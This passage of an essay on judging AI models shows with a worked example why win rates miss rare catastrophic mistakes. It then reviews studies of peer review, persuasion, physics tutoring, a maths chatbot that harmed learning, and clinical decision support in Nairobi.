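In 1,000 cases, the model with the 80% win rate gains 800 units from its wins, loses 194 from its ordinary losses, and loses 1,200 from six grave mistakes. The person who chose it loses an average of 0.6 units per case. The average is negative whenever a grave mistake subtracts more than about 101 units.

The 200 units are invented, but the 3% matches the share of GPT-5's losses that experts rated catastrophic in GDPval's severity study. The harm from such a mistake depends on the work, and can range from an afternoon wasted on a bad slide deck to a death from a wrong dose.

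A win rate is a poor way to find these mistakes. In the example they occur in 0.6% of cases, so a test with 220 independent tasks would have about a one in four chance of containing none. If one occurred and the judge noticed it, the win rate would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Experts make grave mistakes too, and those count in the model's favour. If the expert's answer contained a 200-unit mistake in six of the 800 cases that the model won, the model would avoid 1,200 units of harm, and its average result would change from −0.6 to +0.6. Anyone choosing between the model and the expert therefore needs both error rates. The study in which law professors flagged harmful answers is a rare one that reports both, and the hurried professors did worse than the model. But judges can flag only the mistakes they notice while reading, and the most harmful mistakes may be the ones that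 nobody notices until later.

### When people like what works

Preferred answers sometimes also prove better when they are checked or used. In the Harvard study of peer reviews, the editors preferred the AI reviews, which also contained fewer incorrect claims when checked against the manuscripts. In the persuasion study, the researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, and AI also beat most of the human persuaders on that measure. Both studies are good evidence that a model can be better than skilled people at something other than winning a judge's preference.

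Teaching trials have measured both how students felt and what they learned, although they compare ways of studying rather than written answers. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared a specially designed AI tutor with a well-taught class in a Harvard physics course. Students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and also felt more engaged and motivated, so asking only about their experience would have identified the better method.

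Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than those who couldn't. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it, but they didn't believe they had learned less. A second version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. The ordinary chatbot's answers helped students finish the exercises, which was what they wanted at the time, but didn't help them learn mathematics.

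*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians' opinions of an AI assistant with its effects on their errors and their patients' recovery. The assistant warned some clinicians in Nairobi, Kenya, about possible errors. All of the clinicians who answered a survey thought it had improved their care. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could easily be too small to detect, even in a study of nearly 40,000 visits.
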